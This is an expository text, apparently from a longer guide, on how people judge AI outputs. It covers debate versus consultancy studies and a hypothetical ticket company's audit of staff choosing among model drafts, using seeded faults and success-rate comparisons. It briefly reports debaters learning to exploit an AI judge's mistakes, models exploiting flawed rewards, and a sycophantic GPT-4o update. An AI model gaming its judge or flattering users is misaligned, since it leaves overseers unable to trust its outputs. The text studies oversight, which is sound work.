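People may judge better with help, such as a debate in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, whether or not that answer is right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

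The evidence for debate is weaker than this contrast suggests. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final accuracies differ by about nine points, but judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so that gap could also be due to chance. Even with debate, people did only moderately better than guessing.

Combining several people's votes after a debate, and giving confident voters more weight, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further.

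*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with consultancy. This was true for both people with mainstream views and sceptics, although the mainstream group benefited more.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the adviser is often arguing for the wrong answer. A harder test is whether debate helps more than simply letting people answer the question. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work describes mixed results:

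- Short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions when they couldn't see the full text.
- Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge.
- When the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer directly.

Debate does not remove the influence of presentation either. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that techniques such as jargon and extra length moved 369 people's verdicts an average of 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

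Another option is to have a model write critiques that point out flaws in an answer. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had tested few aids for human evaluators on subtle, misleading errors.

Such tests are essential if people's choices will train the model. In the earlier example, suppose an aid cuts the user's acceptance of plainly wrong answers from 30% to 15% but doesn't help with persuasive ones. On the tasks the model can't solve, her false acceptance rate falls from 40% to 28% at first. After one round of training it rises to 52%, compared with 50% without the aid, because training on her aided choices removes plainly wrong answers faster and leaves mostly persuasive ones. To prevent this, an aid has to make persuasive errors at least as easy to reject as plain ones. APEL's small databases can do this for some queries, because the user can see that an output is wrong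 however convincing the code looks.

A weaker AI model is not a reliable replacement for the human judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Their review also cites two 2026 studies that used debate in training. In one, models trained with debate exploited flawed rewards less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, a weaker AI judge helped improve mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

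## Auditing a generate-and-select pipeline

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because the users who tried it seemed to like it. But approval doesn't show whether people choose well. To find that out, an organisation has to keep the rejected candidates, learn which of them were right, and compare them with what people picked.

A hypothetical company sells concert tickets. A model drafts four replies to each customer's question about refunds, and a support worker who doesn't know the refund rules well picks one to send. The company wants to know whether to let the workers keep choosing on their own, help them choose, or have a program choose instead.

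### Keeping the rejected drafts

If the company logs only the replies it sends, it can count the wrong ones but can't tell whether a right draft was available, so it wouldn't know whether to improve the model or how workers choose. The log should hold the customer's question, the text and screen position of each of the four drafts, and the worker's choice. It should also hold the model's version and any drafts that a filter removed before the worker saw them.

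Workers may ask for four more drafts, send none or edit the one they chose. If a worker corrects a wrong deadline before sending, the company should save both the original and the edited version. Otherwise it would credit her choice with an improvement that came from her editing.

Such a log contains customers' personal details and a close record of each worker's performance. The company should tell both groups what it keeps, remove names where it can and set a date for deleting the rest.

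### Four success rates from the same questions

Experts then grade the drafts for a random sample of questions, without knowing which draft the worker sent. The company needs the success rates of the first draft, a random draft and the selected draft, as well as coverage. All four should come from the same questions, because otherwise the company could mistake the effect of easier questions for better choices by the worker.

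Suppose the experts grade all 1,600 drafts for 400 questions and find 880 of them right:

| Measure | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First draft right | 232 | 58% |
| Random draft right, on average | 220 | 55% |
| Selected draft right | 252 | 63% |
| At least one draft right | 340 | 85% |

The captured gain is (252 − 232)/(340 − 232), or 19%, compared with always sending the first draft, and 27% compared with sending a random draft. The first figure matters more for the decision, because the company would presumably send the first draft if nobody chose. The second is a better measure of the workers' judgement, provided they aren't just following an order that puts good drafts first.

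The workers sent 148 wrong replies. In 60 cases, none of the drafts was correct, so only a better model or a better request could have helped. In the other 88, the worker passed over a correct draft.

The gain of 20 questions is a net figure. Suppose workers replaced a wrong first draft with a right one 52 times and did the reverse 32 times. The 95% interval for the net gain is then

20 ± 1.96 × √(52 + 32 − 20²/400),

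or about 2 to 38 questions. As a share of all 400, that is between 0.5 and 9.5 percentage points.

Suppose choosing takes $2 of a worker's time, and sending a right reply instead of a wrong one saves $30. Choosing pays for itself only if it raises the success rate by more than 2/30, or 6.7 percentage points. The best estimate is 5 points, so the company is probably losing money on this step, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

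Before dropping the step, the company reads the 88 cases and finds that most of the chosen drafts gave a wrong refund deadline. It displays the official deadline beside the drafts and repeats the audit on 400 new questions. The first draft is right 230 times and the selected draft 290 times. That 15-point gain is worth $4.50 per question, or $2.50 after paying for the worker's time. A program choosing among the same drafts gets 250 right, which is worth $1.50 per question and costs almost nothing to run. The company should keep the human choice and continue displaying the deadline. If the program had got 264 or more right, it would have been better to use the program instead.

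The company must test the program on every question, including those that workers already get right. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that could overrule a majority vote among AI-written plans. When the vote had missed a right plan in the top three, the model found it about half the time, better than guessing. But across all the contested cases, it corrected 90 wrong choices and overturned 175 right ones.

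Experts can save time by first grading three drafts per question in shuffled order: the first, the selected one and one drawn at random. They need to read the rest only if none of these is right, because a question counts towards coverage if any draft is right.

### How often workers accept wrong drafts

To measure τ and f, the company can ask workers to mark every draft for a sample of questions as acceptable or not before they choose one. Experts grade the same drafts without seeing the marks. τ is the share of right drafts that workers marked acceptable, and f is the share of wrong drafts that they marked acceptable. Picks alone aren't enough to measure either rate, because a worker sends only one of the four drafts even if all four are acceptable.

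To estimate f to within a margin d at 95% confidence, the number of wrong drafts needed is about

1.96² × f(1 − f)/d².

For f = 0.4 and a margin of 5 points, this gives about 370 wrong drafts. If 45% of drafts are wrong, the experts have to grade about 820 to find that many. Suppose workers accepted 148 of 370 wrong drafts and 296 of 370 right ones. Then f is 40%, τ is 80% and the acceptance ratio is 2, with an interval from about 1.7 to 2.3.

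The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but one worker's judgements tend to resemble each other. If each worker judges ten wrong drafts and the correlation between judgements by the same worker is 0.1, the company needs 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 700. Recruiting more workers helps more than giving the same workers more drafts to judge.

Marking every draft may also make workers read more carefully than usual. The company can check this by comparing their success on questions with and without the marking step.

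An average f can hide a rare error that nearly everyone misses. If such an error occurs in 2% of drafts, experts must review 149 drafts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Waiting for enough examples to measure how often workers accept it could take months, so planting examples is quicker.

### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is a candidate with a known error, placed among the others to measure how often people accept it. The company could change a deadline from 14 days to 30 in a correct draft and record whether the worker sends it. If she does, the system must stop it before it reaches a customer, tell her it was seeded, and let her choose again.

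Airports have done something similar for years. Their X-ray systems insert stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1–4%. When a screener reports a threat, the system shows whether it was an inserted one. If it was, she checks the image again with the inserted picture removed.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who did better on the projected images were more likely to catch people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. So performance on seeded faults can predict performance on real ones, at least when screeners look for the same kinds of object in both.

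Comparing individuals takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. That means 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They consider this enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score affects someone's job. By the formula they used, 0.9 would take nearly 400 tests per person. A company with a few dozen seeded drafts per worker can estimate f for the whole team but should not rank its members.

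Seeded faults also have to look natural. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports how 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. The results suggest that about a third of the images contained visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. A screener who learns to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding real guns.

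The company can reduce this risk by seeding real errors that the model made on earlier questions. It should also ask someone who doesn't know which drafts are seeded to try to identify them. If that person succeeds more often than chance, workers may too, and the measured f will be too low.

### Why people miss rare faults

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this effect, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

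People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they become more willing to answer "nothing there". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards that answer when targets were rare, but no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other things. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

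Such a shift can lower the acceptance ratio even if the worker can still tell right drafts from wrong ones as well as before. Suppose the suspiciousness of right and wrong drafts is normally distributed, with wrong drafts looking two standard deviations more suspicious on average. A worker who sets her threshold for rejection halfway between the two averages accepts 84% of right drafts and 16% of wrong ones, a ratio of 5.3. If faults become rare and she raises her threshold by half a standard deviation, she accepts 93% of right drafts and 31% of wrong ones, and her ratio falls to 3.0.

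The shift should do less harm when she compares four drafts and sends the one that looks best, because it doesn't change how she ranks them. It would still make her less likely to reject all four. She may also read less closely when she expects no faults, which could change her pick. These are inferences from experiments in which people searched pictures, and reading drafts may differ.

### How often to seed

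Seeding makes a fault more common, so it can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a rare letter T among similar shapes. Adding 50 known targets to 250 ordinary trials made students better at finding the unannounced targets too. But the additions also raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%, which is much more seeding than airports use.

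The benefit depended on which targets the researchers seeded. When students looked for both T and O but every seeded target was a T, they got better at finding T but not O. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that this happened because students looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often. If the ticket company seeds only wrong deadlines, its workers may get better at checking deadlines but still miss wrong refund amounts. The audit would then show an improvement that applies only to deadlines.

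The company should therefore seed faults at different rates for measurement and for training. For measurement, it should keep each kind of fault close to its natural frequency. Seeding 3% of drafts would put a seeded fault in about one question in eight, so collecting 370 would take about 3,100 questions. To keep workers alert, the company can seed more often and cover every kind of serious fault, but it should then not treat the resulting f as the rate on ordinary days.

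Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right, probably because most of those messages confirmed that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback only on seeded trials, as they did in their study. Students who got this feedback were more accurate overall, but their advantage was not clearly larger in the blocks with seeded targets, so the two groups may have differed anyway. On this evidence, the company should tell workers when they miss a seeded fault, but not every time they correctly pass a harmless draft.

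It is less clear that seeding improves detection in real work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Two readers are a demanding comparison, so seeding might still help a single reader. A company that can afford a second reader for its riskiest replies should test that too.

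### Tests of cause

The four success rates show how well workers choose but not why. To find out, the company has to run tests in which it varies something at random. It can't replace the workers with a model in these tests, because simulated patients in the UK medical trial chose much better than real people did.

Shuffling the drafts is the easiest way to test for position bias. If position doesn't matter, each of four positions should receive about 100 picks over 400 questions. If the top one receives 140, workers are favouring it, and the company can use the shuffled data to correct for this. The log should keep the model's original order so that the company can still calculate the success rate of its first draft. Because shuffling can make choices worse, the test should be short or cover only some questions.

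The company can also send a random draft instead of the worker's choice on a small share of questions. Graded drafts already show how often a random pick would be right, so this test is useful mainly for results that experts can't grade, such as whether the customer writes again. The worker should make her choice before the system decides whether to use it, since she might skim if she knew it didn't count. If her picks succeed 60% of the time and random ones 50%, the company needs about 4,100 questions, with random drafts sent on 5% of them (about 205), for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

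Some of those customers will get a worse reply than the worker would have sent. The company should tell customers that it runs such tests, limit the tests to questions where it can easily undo a mistake, and remove drafts with known serious faults beforehand. It would be wrong to do this with diagnoses or legal deadlines. For those, people can instead choose among candidates for old cases whose outcomes are known.

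To find the best number of drafts, the company should randomly give workers two, four or eight. It can use logs of eight-draft sets to calculate coverage for two drafts, but not to determine which of the two a worker would have sent, because the other six may have influenced how she read them. Larger sets also take workers longer, so the comparison should include their time.

Finally, the company can follow what happens after a reply goes out. Customers who got a wrong answer may not complain, and the Fitbit study had a similar gap because it could score only users who saw a clinician and reported the diagnosis. Contacting a random sample of customers avoids relying on complaints, though it takes more of their time and some won't reply. If outcomes take a long time to appear, the model may have changed by then. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a rejected draft had been sent,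 so outcomes are most useful when combined with the random picks.

### Recent methods for auditing automatic selectors

Three papers from late 2026 describe audits of programs that choose among a model's answers. Each paper addresses a different question, and each method needs changes before it can be used to audit a person's choices.

#### Finding where right answers get lost

Chen and colleagues asked models to plan responses to disasters by combining 26 specialised tools, such as one for mapping floods. They recorded whether the candidates included a correct plan, whether it passed an automatic format check and whether a majority vote selected it. On 18 to 34 of the 183 tasks, depending on the model and method, a correct plan was available but the vote did not select it. The format check never removed a task's last correct plan.

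In one set of runs, the first plan was right on 107 tasks, the selected plan on 129, and at least one plan on 159. Selection therefore added 22 correct tasks out of a possible 52, a captured gain of 42%.

This method shows where losses occur on a particular set of tasks with known answers, but doesn't guarantee that other tasks will show the same pattern. When a person makes the selection, the stages should be different. A correct draft may be lost because a filter removes it, the worker never opens it, she reads and rejects it, or she chooses it and then spoils it by editing. With a good log, an auditor can tell these cases apart, and each has its own remedy.

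Chen and colleagues also show how easy it is to credit an improvement to the wrong change. A method its designers called tree search found a correct plan on 153 tasks, while ordinary repeated sampling found one on 139. When the researchers gave ordinary sampling the same prompt, it succeeded on 154. A company testing a new display for its drafts should likewise use the same prompt with the old and new displays.

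#### Certifying a whole curve

People often choose N, the number of candidates, by plotting success against N and picking a point that looks good. That point probably looks good partly by luck, so an ordinary 95% interval around it is misleading. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, construct a band that contains the entire curve with 95% confidence, so it remains reliable for any N chosen after seeing the whole plot.

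In each round, the method generates a series of up to 64 answers to every question and records which of the first N answers has the highest score, for every N. It then compares the rounds in pairs. Differences in correctness between the two picks for a question show how much chance affects the result for that question. Because the list of questions is fixed, the method ignores the variation between questions, which accounted for about three quarters of the total variation at N = 64.

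On 100 questions in mathematics, science and engineering, the method needed 79,133 answers to bring the band within about 3 points of the curve on either side, compared with 192,000 for a standard design. When the selector used the model's own confidence, success rose from 73.6% with one answer to 76.7% with 64. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among those generated, reached 96.0%, so the selector captured about 14% of the possible gain.

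The certificate covers those 100 questions, with that model and that selector. Sarkar and Baichoo give a formula for extending it to the population from which the questions were randomly drawn. With 100 questions and 64 values of N, this extension widens the band by about 20 points on each side. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 1,570 questions.

The company should decide in advance to test only two, four and eight drafts, because no support team can read 79,133. It should show each worker any given question only once, since a worker who sees it again may remember her first answer. If the company uses 98.3% confidence intervals for the three success rates, it can be at least 95% confident that all three intervals contain the true rates. Each interval then needs about 50% more questions than a 95% interval of the same width.

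#### Choosing a plan from a pilot

Iyengar starts with a small labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 answers per task, and records which answers are right and which the checker accepts. The method uses these data to predict how well each possible plan would work, such as drawing more answers or checking each one more often, and chooses the plan with the best prediction. On tasks outside the pilot, the chosen plans came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight.

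A pilot can be good evidence for choosing between plans even when it predicts their success rates badly, so it doesn't certify those rates. On a set of programming problems, the largest prediction error averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget. The chosen plan still fell only 0.2 to 1.2 points short of the best, because much of the error affected all plans alike. The formal guarantee is far weaker and, with that many tasks, would allow a shortfall of 60 points or more.

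Forecasting from average error rates was a particular problem. Majority voting among judges added 4.8 points on the graduate-level science questions, but a forecast based on the judges' average rates had predicted 10. Using the rates for each pilot task gave a prediction of 4.6. The ticket company should therefore estimate τ and f separately for simple and complicated refunds before it uses the success formula for predictions.

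A pilot that tests people should use the workers who will do the job, at their normal pace, because keen volunteers would probably make fewer mistakes. The company should repeat the pilot when the model changes, as Iyengar recommends for automatic checkers, and when the screen layout or the team changes.

### When experts disagree or nobody knows the answer

Experts sometimes disagree about whether a draft is right, so they should grade it separately. Agreement means little if one has seen the other's verdict. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, three reviewers confirmed all 60 of a language model's labels, but they could see the labels as they worked. The finding that 57 of the 60 selected plans contained real errors therefore has weaker support than three independent gradings would have given it.

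The company can calculate the captured gain separately from each expert's grades. If one expert's grades give 27% and another's give 25%, their disagreements hardly matter for the decision. If the second figure is −5%, the company should find out what the experts disagree about before it changes anything. The refund rules may be ambiguous, in which case no choice among drafts can fix the problem.

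Grading errors distort coverage more than they distort the other rates. Suppose an expert mistakes 5% of wrong drafts for right ones. If all four drafts in a set are wrong, there is a 19% chance that the expert marks at least one as right, and with 20 drafts the chance is 64%. These errors make coverage look too high and make it seem that workers passed over right drafts when there were none. A second expert should check any draft that is the only one in its set marked right.

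For matters of taste, the company can ask the intended audience to compare the selected candidate with a random one, without saying which is which. If a café's customers prefer the owner's choice of poster 65% of the time, she is choosing better than chance for them. Measuring captured gain also requires knowing the best poster in the set, and the poster with the highest average rating probably owes some of that rating to luck. One group of customers should therefore identify the best poster and another should rate it.

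Even experts may not know which of several research ideas or business plans is best. But they can copy a sound-looking proposal, add one serious flaw to the copy, and see whether people prefer the original. This tests whether people catch that flaw, but not whether they can find the best of four proposals with no planted flaws.

An organisation can also show people the same set of proposals some weeks later, in a new order. If their picks change about as often as random picks would, they contain little information about quality. Consistent picks can still be wrong, because people may repeat the same mistake. If it can afford to, the organisation can also carry out a few of the rejected proposals, chosen at random, and compare their results with those of the selected ones.
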